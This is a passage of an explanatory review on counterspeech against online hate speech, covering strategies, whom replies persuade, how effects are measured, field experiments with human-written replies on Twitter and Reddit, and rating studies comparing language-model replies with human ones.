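# Counterspeech written by language models: who it persuades and how the same ability can serve hate

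## What counterspeech is, whom it may persuade, and how a model writes it

Counterspeech is a reply that challenges hate speech or tries to discourage it, without removing it. In the United States, people usually trace the idea to Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for harmful speech, where there is time for discussion, is "more speech, not enforced silence". The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech* recounts that history and describes the volunteers who now write counterspeech on social media, some alone and some in groups of thousands. More recently, researchers have used large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce their own, to write counterspeech.

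### Hate speech and toxic comments

International human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a broad working definition that covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, nationality, gender or another part of their identity. A toxic comment is rude, insulting or threatening and likely to drive others out of a discussion, whether or not it mentions a group.

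Toxicity and hate speech overlap only partly. An invented comment under a local news story about evening language classes might read, "Why are we paying for this? Immigrants never bother to learn the language anyway." It contains no swearing or threats, so software that looks for rudeness might well miss it. But it disparages a whole group because of where its members come from. It is about as mild as hate speech gets, and plenty of people would hesitate to call it that. A stream of swearing at a referee is toxic but isn't hate speech.

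### Ways of answering

Most lists of counterspeech strategies derive from *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, a guide by Benesch, Ruths and colleagues based on two years of research on Twitter. Later researchers added and dropped strategies, but six recur: presenting facts, pointing out a contradiction, warning of consequences, showing empathy, denouncing the comment as hateful, and using humour.

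A reply to the comment about the language classes could point out a contradiction: "You say they never learn, and you want to close the place where they'd learn?" It could give a warning: "Your full name is on this account, and your next employer can read it." Or it could show empathy: "It's lonely when you can't chat with the people next door. My neighbour feels the same, and she's in the Tuesday class." The last reply also includes a small fact. *Thou shalt not hate* (2018), an early study that sorted real comments by strategy, notes that such mixtures are common.

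The labels for counterspeech strategies are imprecise. Schirch, Radivojevic and Buerger (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Response Strategies to Toxic Online Content*, complain that some papers study "empathy" without making clear whether they mean empathy for the people under attack or for the attacker. Their taxonomy sorts 25 strategies into five groups and puts these two kinds of empathy in different groups.

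Fact-checking is the most disputed strategy. Benesch and colleagues discourage it because people with entrenched views tend to bend new facts to fit the conclusion they already hold. *CrowdCounter* (2024), a collection of replies sorted by type, leaves facts out on similar grounds. But Benesch and colleagues were thinking of the person who posted the comment, and they allow that a correction may still do some good for uninformed people reading along. So it is hard to judge a strategy without saying whom it is meant to persuade.

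### Sender, bystander, target

Counterspeech may persuade the sender of the hateful comment, a bystander who only reads the exchange, or the target, who is either the person the comment attacks or a member of the group it attacks.

The most ambitious hope for the sender is a changed belief. This happened to Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, an American congregation notorious for its hatred of gay people, and ran a Twitter account to spread its message. Strangers who argued with her there, often kindly, slowly led her to doubt the church's teachings, and she left the church. More modest successes are an apology, a deleted post, or fewer hateful posts in the following weeks.

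A reply can get those modest results without persuading anybody. Benesch and colleagues describe how students at the University of Illinois attacked their chancellor under a hashtag with racist and misogynist tweets because she had not cancelled classes on a freezing Monday. Alumni warned them that employers would be able to see what they wrote, and many of the students deleted their tweets. The warnings deterred them by showing that the tweets could hurt their job prospects, but nothing in the account suggests that they thought any better of the chancellor. Benesch and colleagues do not know whether such warnings change behaviour for long, and they note that a sender may carry on under a pseudonym.

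Many counterspeakers say they write mainly for bystanders. These include what practitioners call the "movable middle", people who read heated threads without holding firm views on the subject, and readers who already agree with the counterspeakers but don't dare say so. Counterspeech might succeed if a reader does not take up the hateful view. It might also succeed by making a norm visible, so that people scrolling past see that others disapprove of the comment and perhaps a few join in.

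Counterspeech succeeds for the target of hate speech when the target feels supported, even if the sender remains as hostile as before. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023), a review of 90 papers, describes this as showing people who may feel afraid or threatened that they are not alone and that many others do not share the sender's attitudes.

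A reply can serve one of these aims without serving the others. The warning about the next employer may be the most likely of the three invented replies to get the comment deleted, but it offers very little to an immigrant who has just read that people like her never bother, and it gives a bystander no reason to think the comment is false.

### What studies count as an effect

Researchers measure at least four different things, and a good result on one is weak evidence for the others.

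Perceived persuasiveness is a rater's guess at how persuasive a message would be to someone else. It is widely used because it is easy to collect. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the wider field, warns that readers can rate a message as very persuasive without changing their own minds. The two are easy to confuse. Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026), in *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, asked 37 online participants to take a bystander's point of view and rate how well each reply would discourage others from agreeing with a hateful claim. They conclude that the best kind of reply "significantly reduces agreement with the hateful claim", but the questionnaire measured only participants' opinions about what other people would do, not anyone's actual agreement.

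Attitude change is a difference in what a person says they believe or feel before and after a message. Researchers measure it with surveys or interviews, which depend on honest answers. Behaviour change is a difference in what a person does, such as deleting a post or posting less hate, and researchers can measure it without questioning anyone. A backfire is an effect opposite to the one intended, such as more hateful posts after a reply than before.

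Counting hate across thousands of posts takes software, and many studies rely on a toxicity score, even though toxic text is not always hateful. The score is a classifier's rating, from 0 to 1, of how toxic a text appears. For years the standard source of such scores was Perspective API, a service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) traced 241 papers that used or critiqued it, 50 of which used it to measure online discourse. The service closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers who want to repeat those studies will need another classifier, whose scores may not match the old ones.

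A more serious weakness of the toxicity score is that a sender who drops the insults but keeps the contempt would look like a success. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the computing research, shows that rewording a toxic sentence politely can leave its prejudice intact.

The last of the four is reader engagement, which includes likes, shares, views and further comments. *Thou shalt not hate* found that comments expressing affiliation with the sender or the target drew more likes than any other type. Schirch and colleagues consider such numbers weak evidence of impact, since a post that amuses or infuriates people can get plenty of attention without changing anything. Civil replies from bystanders are better evidence, because they are what the counterspeaker hoped for.

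### Why people turned to machines

The first reason is volume. The largest volunteer network, #iamhere, has more than 150,000 members in 17 countries, but its administrators pick only a few hateful comments at a time for everyone to answer. Good replies are slow to write. The experts who worked with Martone and colleagues spent about eight minutes on each reply, even though they were revising a machine's draft and already had the relevant documents.

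The work also wears people down. Hasnain Kazim, a German journalist whose parents came from Pakistan, decided in 2016 to answer as much of his hate mail as he could. He answered hundreds of messages and found it dispiriting. People who reply also risk retaliation from the sender or the sender's friends. Ping, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Counter*, surveyed 458 people in the United States and found that women, younger and more educated people, and those who regularly see hate online worried more about exposure, retaliation and harassment by third parties. The last group's worry is a particular problem because they are the people best placed to respond.

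A language model can write any number of replies, and people who want to retaliate against an automated account can't call its employer or publish its home address. The Future of Free Speech has been developing an application that drafts a reply in the user's own voice and lets the user decide whether to post it. This saves effort and some distress, but users who post the draft under their own name are as exposed to retaliation as if they had written it themselves.

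### Three ways to make a model write the reply

The simplest method is prompting, or giving the model written instructions. A bare prompt contains only the comment about the language classes and a request to respond. Bonaldi and colleagues report that models without specific directions tend to use general strategies such as denouncing. The result is something like "It's important to recognize that generalizations about immigrants are harmful", which would fit many other comments equally well.

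A better prompt names a strategy, such as using one friendly sentence to point out the contradiction. *Echoes of Norms* (2026), a study of counterspeech bots, defines eight strategies by combining three two-way choices: sentence type (a question, for instance), tone, and whether the reply appeals to reason or feelings. A prompt can also describe the stereotype behind the comment, which in this case might be that immigrants don't want to fit in. Damo, Urios Alacreu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deconstructing Stereotypes*, and the replies in English, Italian and Spanish were more specific, more factual and better argued than those from a plain prompt.

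The prompt can also include context. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), Cima, Miaschi and colleagues gave their model up to two earlier messages from the thread, and either ten of the sender's past posts or a summary of twenty. If the person who wrote the language-class comment had spent the month complaining about local taxes, the reply could start with what the classes cost.

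Strictly defined, generic counterspeech is a prewritten reply sent unchanged to many senders of hate speech, and contextualized counterspeech is a reply written for a particular message, conversation or sender. Cima and colleagues use "generic" for replies that a model writes from the toxic message alone, which are contextualized under the strict definition. Two studies that both compare "generic" with "contextualized" replies may therefore not be comparing the same things.

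Fine-tuning changes the model itself. A developer collects many hateful comments, each paired with a reply that answers it, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is more likely to produce similar replies. The model then needs little instruction because it has learned the style of the examples. Cima and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B, a fairly small open model from 2023, on data that included 2,974 Reddit comments with replies written by people.

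A model learns to write like the people who wrote its training examples. Bonaldi and colleagues note that crowd workers, who are not experts, often just denounce the hate, which is acceptable but has little substance. A model trained on their replies would probably only tell our commenter to stop generalizing. Experts write more varied replies but cost much more.

Neither method supplies the model with reliable facts. Martone and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that asked for fact-based replies without providing any facts, and often got invented ones. Retrieval addresses this problem by finding a trustworthy document and adding it to the prompt. For the language-class comment, a program could pull out key phrases such as "immigrants" and "learn the language" and search a store of vetted texts. Suppose it finds a council report with 240 people on the waiting list for the classes.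 The prompt now holds the comment, the report, some guidelines on tone and an instruction to use only the report. The model might write: "The council's report shows 240 people waiting for a place. They are bothering to learn, but there aren't enough places." This refutes the word "never" in the comment but doesn't address whether the classes are worth the money.

Martone and colleagues did most of the search by hand. They spent about five person-months narrowing 8,920 fact-checking articles to 108 hateful claims and matching each claim to a fact-check and to material from campaigning organizations that rebuts the stereotype. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote three two-sentence replies to each claim, one based on the fact-check, one on the campaigners' material and one on both.

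Professional fact-checkers and staff of non-governmental organizations (NGOs) reviewed all 324 replies and left about 40 per cent unchanged. Fact-checkers left 55 per cent of their share unchanged, compared with only 29 per cent for the NGO staff. This may be partly because the two groups mostly saw different kinds of reply, but the NGO staff also changed more of the replies that drew on both sources. The words they cut most often included "important" and "recognize", which earlier studies had found that other models overused. Those models were all old by late 2026.

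One edit shows what the experts contributed. The hateful claim cited Barack Obama in support of tighter borders. The model replied that he had "expressed concerns" but did not think securing the borders was enough, and it ended with a sentence on the importance of recognizing immigrants' contributions. The fact-checker added that this was in 2005, when Obama was a senator, kept the point about borders, and deleted the last sentence.

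## The human baseline: what happens when people write the replies

Before language models could write counterspeech, several research teams tested human-written replies on the senders of real hateful messages. Their results set a low baseline for language models to beat. In the two largest experiments with replies on Twitter, the best kinds of reply led roughly four to eight more people in every hundred to delete a post. Neither experiment showed convincingly that senders posted less hate afterwards.

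### Two experiments with empathy

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment, *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, over eight weeks from November 2020. They searched Twitter for English-language tweets that attacked immigrants or ethnic minorities, checked them by hand, and analysed 1,350 senders. They assigned the senders to groups at random, so any later difference between the groups should come from the replies, not from who received them. About 40 per cent of the senders got no reply. The others got a single public reply within a day, from one of six accounts that did not reveal the owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality.

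The team tried three strategies. The empathy replies were messages such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". The warnings reminded senders that friends and family could see the tweet too. The humorous replies were pictures of animals with captions such as "It's time to stop tweeting". In 2024 another team gave some of these strategies to a language model.

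Only empathy had a consistent effect. Senders who got the empathy reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet, and they sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. These effects were 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations, respectively, both small compared with how much senders typically differ from the average.

The evidence for a drop in later xenophobic tweets is weaker than the evidence for deletions. Hangartner and colleagues had not planned to analyse that count on its own, and a difference at least this large would turn up about six times in a hundred even if the replies had no effect. The same senders posted about 92 fewer tweets overall, and xenophobic tweets accounted for only one or two of these. The share of their tweets that was xenophobic, which the team had planned to analyse, did not change detectably. The replies may have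 made people tweet less in general, and Hangartner and colleagues ask future researchers to watch for such "chilling" effects. Hangartner told the University of Zurich's news service that they had "certainly not found a panacea".

A year later, some of the same researchers tested which kind of empathy works. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned the senders of 2,102 xenophobic messages, most of whom were probably in the United States, to receive one of four kinds of reply or, as before, no reply. One reply asked the sender to imagine being, for example, an Asian American reading the tweet. Another asked the sender to recall the last time someone attacked them on Twitter. In a third, the counterspeaker mentioned a friend from the targeted group who had received similar tweets and was hurt every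 time. The fourth expressed disapproval without appealing to anyone's point of view.

Without a reply, 5.1 per cent of senders deleted their tweet. Across the three perspective strategies, 8.7 per cent did, or about one extra deletion for every 28 replies. After disapproving replies the figure was 6.6 per cent, which is too close to the other two to show that disapproval works better than no reply or worse than the perspective strategies. The reply about a friend's experience, which most resembles the 2021 empathy message, raised deletion by 0.12 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the earlier message. First estimates often shrink like this when researchers repeat an experiment.

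The evidence on later hate is weaker still. In the four weeks after the reply, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6 per cent of the control group's output and 0.3 per cent of the output of senders who had received a perspective reply. There were so few such tweets that the difference could easily be chance. Derksen presented a conference abstract with the same title that listed a fall in new xenophobic messages among the results, but the published analysis doesn't support that finding.

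Gennaro and colleagues also measured how far other users spread or endorsed the hateful tweets. Tweets in the control group received an average of 1.98 likes over the four weeks, compared with 0.91 for those that drew a perspective reply. Retweets were also lower, but not by enough to rule out chance. Deletions account for some of the difference in likes because the team counted a deleted tweet as having none. But the replies caused fewer than four extra deletions per hundred tweets, so deletion can't explain much of the difference unless people mostly deleted their popular tweets. The difference in likes is only just statistically significant, and it is no longer significant once the team corrects for testing several outcomes.

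Few of the senders' answers suggested that they had changed their minds. Of 418 answers to the counterspeech, 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account that had replied, and the rest were neutral. Over the same four weeks, Twitter suspended 253 of the 2,441 accounts that the team started with, about one in ten.

### Who sends the reply

Both teams made their accounts deliberately bland. Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, had earlier kept the message the same and varied the apparent sender instead. He found 242 white men who had tweeted a racist slur for black people at another user. He left some alone as a control group and sent the others a message reminding them that such language hurts real people. The message came from an account with a white or a black cartoon face and either at most ten followers or a little over 500, which Munger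 had bought.

Only the white account with the larger following clearly reduced the use of the slur. Compared with the control group, the men it addressed used the word 0.26 fewer times a day in the first week and 0.11 fewer over the first month. After two months, Munger could no longer detect a difference. He estimates that the 50 men in this group tweeted the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the message, an average of about 3.7 fewer per man.

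The wording was the same in every condition, so the account's apparent race and standing must have made the difference. Better-written replies may therefore not be enough, because a language model can improve the wording but can't make the person receiving the reply respect whoever posts it.

Munger also found a backfire among men who showed their real name or face. Those who heard from the black account with few followers used the slur more often than before. The anonymous men were the ones who responded to a stranger's disapproval, though he had expected them to care least about it. But only 84 men showed a name or face, and they were spread over five conditions, so the evidence for the backfire comes from fewer than about twenty people.

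Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, came closer to automating the work with a bot that assembled replies from phrases people had written in advance. Software monitored two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk, for personal attacks, and the bot answered each one three to six minutes later. Each reply expressed disapproval, appealed to a general norm of respect, or reminded the attacker that the other person was a real human being. The team wanted users to take the bot for a person, so they bought an account with a posting history and had someone use it every day to discuss things like octopuses and jazz albums.

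The outcome was the share of a user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before and after the reply. It fell from 2.3 to 1.7 per cent after disapproval, from 2.1 to 1.4 after the appeal to norms, and from 2.5 to 2.0 after the empathy message, while a control group stayed at about 2 per cent. The bot's replies were thus followed by five to seven fewer attacks per thousand comments, and disapproval did no worse than empathy. Personal attacks differ from hate speech, which may partly explain why the strategies' results differ from those on Twitter.

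This study is weaker evidence than the Twitter experiments because it did not randomly assign who got a reply. The 437 control users came from other forums, and their "before" period ended at a random moment. For the 454 users who got a reply from the bot, that period ended just after an attack. If people attack others in bursts, some of the fall in attacks would have happened without the reply. Bilewicz and colleagues also kept only users who commented at least as much after the reply as before it, so the results leave out anyone who left because the bot annoyed them. Four of the seven authors worked for Samurai Labs, the company whose software detected the attacks.

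### Newcomers to hate forums

Experimenters can send only a limited number of replies. Observational studies examine what happened after replies that ordinary users had already written, often thousands of them. The most informative one looked at whether newcomers to hate subreddits, Reddit forums where members routinely disparage some group, keep posting there after encountering counterspeech. The researchers have published two versions of the study, with different answers.

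Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2024), in *Hostile Counterspeech Drives Users From Hate Subreddits*, compared newcomers in 25 forums who got a reply to their first post with similar newcomers who got none. Polite counterspeech did not seem to drive anyone out, but a single hostile reply made newcomers about 10 per cent more likely to leave, according to Lee (2024) in a University of Southern California article, *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Countering Hate Speech on Reddit*. An earlier study of Reddit, *No Love Among Haters* (2023), also linked attacks and negativity in replies of any kind to newcomers giving up on hateful forums. Keith Burghardt, who worked on the 2024 study, still advised against hostility because it could start flame wars or push people towards more extreme forums where nobody would challenge them.

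*Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) followed 16,513 newcomers across 104 hate subreddits. In the final version, receiving counterspeech in general was associated with a two-percentage-point lower chance of posting again in another thread of the same forum. Newcomers who received replies containing hate speech were about three points more likely to continue.

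Hostility no longer seemed to help, although two years earlier the project had credited only hostile replies. The two-point drop remained when Hickey and colleagues left out the toxic replies. With only the toxic replies included, the estimate suggested that newcomers were more likely to stay, but it was too uncertain to mean much, so the project now had solid evidence only for non-toxic replies.

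Several parts of the method changed at once, so it is hard to say which of them altered the result. The most important change may be how the team identified counterspeech. In 2024 they trained a fairly small classifier on hand-labelled comments. For the final version they used Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model from Meta, and checked a sample of its decisions. About 81 per cent of the comments it marked as counterspeech were correctly marked, compared with 26 to 34 per cent for the smaller models the team tried.

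Those errors matter because counterspeech is rare in a hate forum, at about 7 per cent of the comments in one labelled sample, so even a decent classifier will mislabel many other comments as counterspeech. One likely mistake is counting an established member's insult to a newcomer, which is hostile and might well drive the newcomer away. If the 2024 classifier often made that mistake, it would explain why hostility looked so effective. Hickey and colleagues do not say that this happened.

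The 2024 version included any newcomer who wasn't arguing against the forum, but the final version also narrowed the comparison to those whose first comment contained hate speech. The researchers then sorted these newcomers into groups of three, in which one person had received counterspeech, one a different kind of reply and one no reply. The people in each group were similar in what they had written, how busy the thread was and how active they had been on Reddit before. This helps to separate the effect of being contradicted from the effect of getting any reply.

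The more toxic the counterspeech a newcomer received, the more likely it also was to draw a toxic answer in the thread. Ordinary users' counterspeech in these forums was almost twice as toxic as surrounding comments that were neither hate speech nor counterspeech. Politeness alone would set a machine's replies apart from the typical human reply, and the 2026 evidence suggests it would not make them less effective.

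### How senders answer

In *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected 5,723 pairs from Reddit, each made up of a hateful comment and a counterspeech reply, and checked what the hateful commenter did next in the same conversation. In 33 per cent of cases the commenter did not return, in 20 per cent they posted more hate, and in 47 per cent they posted a comment that was not hateful.

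The last figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because a comment without hate in it can still defend everything the sender said before. The sample also leaves out replies that nobody followed up, because the team could not tell whether those threads had ended naturally. This removed nearly half of the hateful comments they had found, probably including many whose senders went quiet. Their definition of hate is also broad enough to include toxic comments that aren't hate speech. In one exchange they reproduce, a vegan abuses someone who can't resist the smell of fast food, another user says that people like that give vegans a bad name, and the vegan responds with more insults.

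Senders were more likely to come back when the reply addressed them as "you" or used negative and fearful language, and less likely when it expressed positive emotion. Among senders who did come back, respectful wording in the reply was associated with non-hateful comments, and exclamations with hateful ones. These correlations are a weak basis for advice, because people probably write more respectfully to senders who already seem reasonable.

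The prediction models in the same study give some support to that doubt. The best one, given both the hateful comment and the reply, scored 0.83 out of 1 at predicting whether the sender would return, compared with 0.57 for always guessing "yes". But the same kind of model scored 0.78 when given only the hateful comment. Much of what a sender will do seems to depend on the sender and the argument already under way. Song and colleagues suggest using such models to screen replies, including machine-written ones, for those most likely to get a good reaction.

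### Organised groups

Most counterspeakers act alone, but in Germany two organised groups opposed each other on Twitter. Reconquista Germanica supported the anti-immigration party Alternative für Deutschland, and in April 2018 other citizens founded Reconquista Internet to oppose that group. In *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.15 million tweets from 2015 to 2018. The tweets came from discussions under posts by news outlets, journalists and politicians, and most were written by the general public. The researchers used classifiers to score every tweet for style of argument, emotional tone and hatefulness. They then looked at what followed each style in the next tweet, the rest of the discussion and the following days.

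Plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they offered no facts. The study's example is a remark that "most people don't care what politics are pursued". This is a much lower standard than most guides to counterspeech set. Sarcasm was also sometimes associated with better discussions, particularly when the organised groups were present.

It is less clear whether organising itself helped. Hate and toxicity dipped after Reconquista Internet appeared, then began to rise again, though by the end of 2018 they had not returned to their earlier level. But there were also large street protests that summer, so either the group or the protests could have caused the dip. Lasser and colleagues also found more hate and toxicity in tweets that resembled those of Reconquista Internet than in neutral ones, and more still in tweets that resembled those of Reconquista Germanica.

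### The weakly committed

Observational data cannot show whether the replies caused any of this, because people choose whom to answer. In the hate subreddits, hateful comments were 13.5 times as likely to draw counterspeech as other comments. Hickey and colleagues therefore studied only hateful comments and matched newcomers on thirteen other features, but matching can remove only measured differences. A newcomer who sounded half-hearted, for example, might have drawn a reply for that reason and might also have been about to lose interest anyway.

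A newcomer who stops posting on a forum has not necessarily changed their mind. They may keep reading without posting or move to a forum where nobody objects. The Twitter experiments have the same limitation. None of these teams asked the senders what they believed, so they measured changes in behaviour but not in attitude.

With those cautions, the pattern suggests that the people who move are the least committed. Hickey and colleagues speculate that many of the newcomers who left were only toying with beliefs they couldn't express elsewhere. That is plausible, but the researchers did not study long-standing members, the natural comparison.

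An experiment in Nigeria offers some support, although it used advertisements, not replies. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, studied 73,136 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had posted, shared or liked ethnic hate at least twice. They targeted about half of them, chosen at random, with a 42-second video in which Nigerian celebrities asked people to stop posting hate about other ethnic groups. Over 20 weeks, the targeted users posted and shared 2.5 per cent less hate than the rest. Fewer than half of the targeted users received the video, and the estimated reduction among those who did was 5.5 per cent.

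Users whose earlier posts had contained relatively little hate posted 3.2 per cent less of it. Jahani and colleagues found no reliable change among the more hateful half, but the estimate for that half is uncertain, so the two halves may have reacted similarly. Total posting also fell, by 4.6 per cent. Hangartner and colleagues likewise saw users post less overall after their empathy replies.

Munger's results fit this explanation less well. He picked men who regularly swore or used slurs and had aimed a notorious slur at a particular person. Some of them still used slurs less for a month after one message from an account with a decent following whose owner appeared to share their race. They may not have been weakly committed, only sensitive to what such a person thought of them. Nobody has yet sent the same replies at random to newcomers and veterans, which would distinguish these explanations.

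## Rating studies: which replies readers judge persuasive

Much of the research on machine-written counterspeech relies on ratings instead of experiments on people who send hateful messages. Raters who compared machine and human replies directly have mostly preferred the machine's. These preferences are weaker evidence of persuasiveness than they seem, because the human replies were often poor and the raters were usually guessing how someone else would react.

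### Machine and human replies side by side

Lin, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias*, made the most direct comparison of human and machine replies. They collected 853 offensive Twitter comments about news articles, each with a reply from another user, and had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reply to the same comments. Crowd workers read a comment with both replies and chose the reply that would better convince them if they had written the comment. Of these workers, 77.4 per cent chose GPT-4's reply.

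The human replies were easy to beat. About 16 per cent of them were hostile, compared with 7 per cent of GPT-4's, and another 17 per cent were humorous or sarcastic. GPT-4's replies were also more than twice as long as the human ones. The raters only imagined having written the comment. Someone who hasn't publicly insulted anybody has no position to defend, and is probably easier to persuade than someone who has.

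Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, asked 26 volunteers to judge nine replies to each of ten hateful messages. Language models wrote eight of the replies, four from a plain prompt and four with added summaries of passages retrieved from United Nations and European Union documents. The ninth came from MultiTarget-CONAN, a widely used collection that people and a machine produced together. The volunteers judged the collection's replies effective in 48 of 260 cases. The models' counts ranged from 109 to 197, with the highest going to a Llama model given the summaries.

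Volunteers who belonged to one of the groups under attack judged 43 per cent of the plain-prompt replies effective, compared with 53 per cent among the other volunteers. For replies written with retrieved documents, the figures were 68 and 71 per cent. Twenty-six people are too few to draw firm conclusions from the gap, but it is a reason to ask such readers separately. "Effective" was defined loosely, as likely to influence either the sender or the audience.

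Neither study compared the models with the best human replies. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) gives some evidence of how weak the usual human replies are. It uses about 1,400 human-written replies from a research collection, all of them already marked by five specialists in hate speech. The specialists gave 95 per cent of these replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for specific and coherent argument. They also gave half of the replies the lowest of three marks for whether someone could use them without editing. Outscoring such replies doesn't show that a model can outscore a practised counterspeaker. Damo and colleagues likewise say that their own comparison is not evidence that machine-written counterspeech is inherently better.

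Mun, Vianna and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Denouncing Hate*, reached a less favourable view of language models, though indirectly. They wrote six short answers to each of ten common stereotypes, one per strategy. In reply to the claim that immigrants never bother to learn the language, general denouncing would call it a hurtful generalization, a counterexample would mention a neighbour who takes language classes, and "broadening" would point out that some people everywhere are bad at languages. Crowd workers then picked the two answers they found most convincing. Broadening was the most common first choice and denouncing the least common. Counterexamples also did well, as did answers that named other qualities of the group or explained where the stereotype came from.

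Mun and colleagues then counted how often people and GPT-4 used each strategy. Some of the human comments came from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. About 33 per cent of the successful comments there contained general denouncing, compared with 56 per cent of GPT-4's replies. Counterexamples appeared in 44 per cent of the successful comments and 32 per cent of GPT-4's replies. Mun and colleagues conclude that machines often use strategies that people find less convincing.

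But nobody in that study rated human replies against machine replies, and the strategy counts do not clearly favour the human ones. On the short hateful messages in MultiTarget-CONAN, GPT-4 denounced the message in 97 per cent of its replies. It also used every other strategy more often than the collection's own replies, averaging about four strategies per reply against fewer than two. A reply that denounces a message and then gives a good counterexample may still persuade readers. GPT-4 also labelled the strategies for these counts, and its labels matched the researchers' own only moderately well.

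Another 2023 study, *What Makes Good Counterspeech?* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2023), included no human replies, though it is sometimes taken as a win for ChatGPT. It showed 29 people 60 hateful tweets, each with replies from three systems. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two earlier OpenAI models, filled gaps in prewritten templates, while ChatGPT wrote freely. The participants preferred ChatGPT's reply 41 per cent of the time, GPT-3's 35 per cent and GPT-2's 17 per cent, and otherwise chose none of them. ChatGPT did "most consistently well" in the sense that its ratings varied less from tweet to tweet. On whether a reply would comfort the target or help bystanders empathise, ChatGPT and GPT-3 both scored about 3.5 out of 5, with no statistically significant difference.

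Zheng and colleagues also report that preferences depended on whether a reply reflected a correct understanding of the tweet and named the right group, not on how effective people thought it would be. If that is right, asking people which reply they prefer is a poor way to learn which one they expect to work. The analysis is a little circular, though, because it used only people's ratings of the reply they had chosen. For instance, chosen replies that did not name the group were more likely to be ChatGPT's, probably because ChatGPT named the group less often than the other two systems.

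A model can also help a person write. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 550 people to answer posts sceptical of vaccines, either alone or with one of three AI writing tools. People with a tool rated their replies about 6.1 out of 7 for effectiveness, compared with 5.7 for those who wrote alone. They also thought their replies sounded less like them, at about 5.8 compared with 6.3. The tools did not make people more willing to post their replies, which may be the more useful finding. Both ratings came from the writers themselves, and the posts were not hateful.

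### Telling the two apart

A rater can often tell that a machine wrote a reply. In *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech*, Song, Mamidisetty and colleagues (2024) used four methods to have Llama 2 write about 54,000 replies to hateful Reddit posts. They compared these with about 29,000 human replies, half from ordinary Reddit users and half from crowd workers. For three of the methods, including simple prompting, a small classifier correctly labelled at least 99 per cent of the replies as human or machine-written. Two research assistants labelled 94 to 96 per cent correctly.

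Replies from fine-tuned models were much harder to identify as machine-written. The classifier's accuracy fell to 86 per cent and the assistants' to 55 per cent, barely better than chance. Yet the two assistants agreed on 94 per cent of these samples. They evidently shared an idea of how a machine writes, but it helped them little with a model that had learned from human replies.

The machine replies were more polite on average than the human ones and used more words that express certainty. All but the fine-tuned ones also used more positive words. The human replies expressed more anger and other negative emotion. The machine replies' certainty is a concern because few raters will check a claim, so an invented one stated confidently could earn a good rating. In *Debunking with Dialogue?*, Lisker, Gottschalk and Mihaljević (2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral on conspiracy theories and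 found that the models frequently invented facts, sources or figures.

The human replies also varied. On a five-point scale for how closely a reply addressed the post, Reddit users' replies often scored 4 or 5, prompted replies typically scored 3, and crowd workers' replies had a median of 2.5. Many of the crowd workers' replies followed a template, such as "Use of such language or words is not acceptable", and the assistants sometimes thought these were machine-written. People who reply because a post has annoyed them apparently read it more closely than people who are paid to reply, which matters for any study whose "human" replies come from crowd workers.

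The largest study in this group gives some reason to doubt Song and colleagues' expectation that more human-like replies work better, at least in raters' opinions.

### Adding the conversation and the sender's history

Cima and colleagues tested whether a model writes better replies when it has more information about the sender and the discussion. They built 36 versions of their Llama 2 system, which differed in what the prompt contained, whether the team had fine-tuned the model, and what data they had used to do so. Each version wrote one reply to each of 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about American politics, for a total of 4,608 replies. Most of the comments were obscene or insulting, so the results apply more to toxic comments in general than to hate speech.

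To narrow the versions down to a number that people could rate, the team first ranked them all with automatic scores. They kept the best and worst versions from each of three groups: those that used information about the forum or conversation, those that used information about the sender, and those that used both. They added the plain prompt, which contained only the toxic comment, as a baseline. They then took 20 typical replies from each of these seven versions.

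One group of 2,444 crowd workers saw only the toxic comment and the reply. Another group of 2,353 also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the sender's interests and writing style. Each person rated 14 replies on five-point scales. The questions included whether the reply was suitable as counterspeech (the team calls this adequacy), would persuade the sender to rejoin the conversation civilly, and would steer the whole conversation back to civility.

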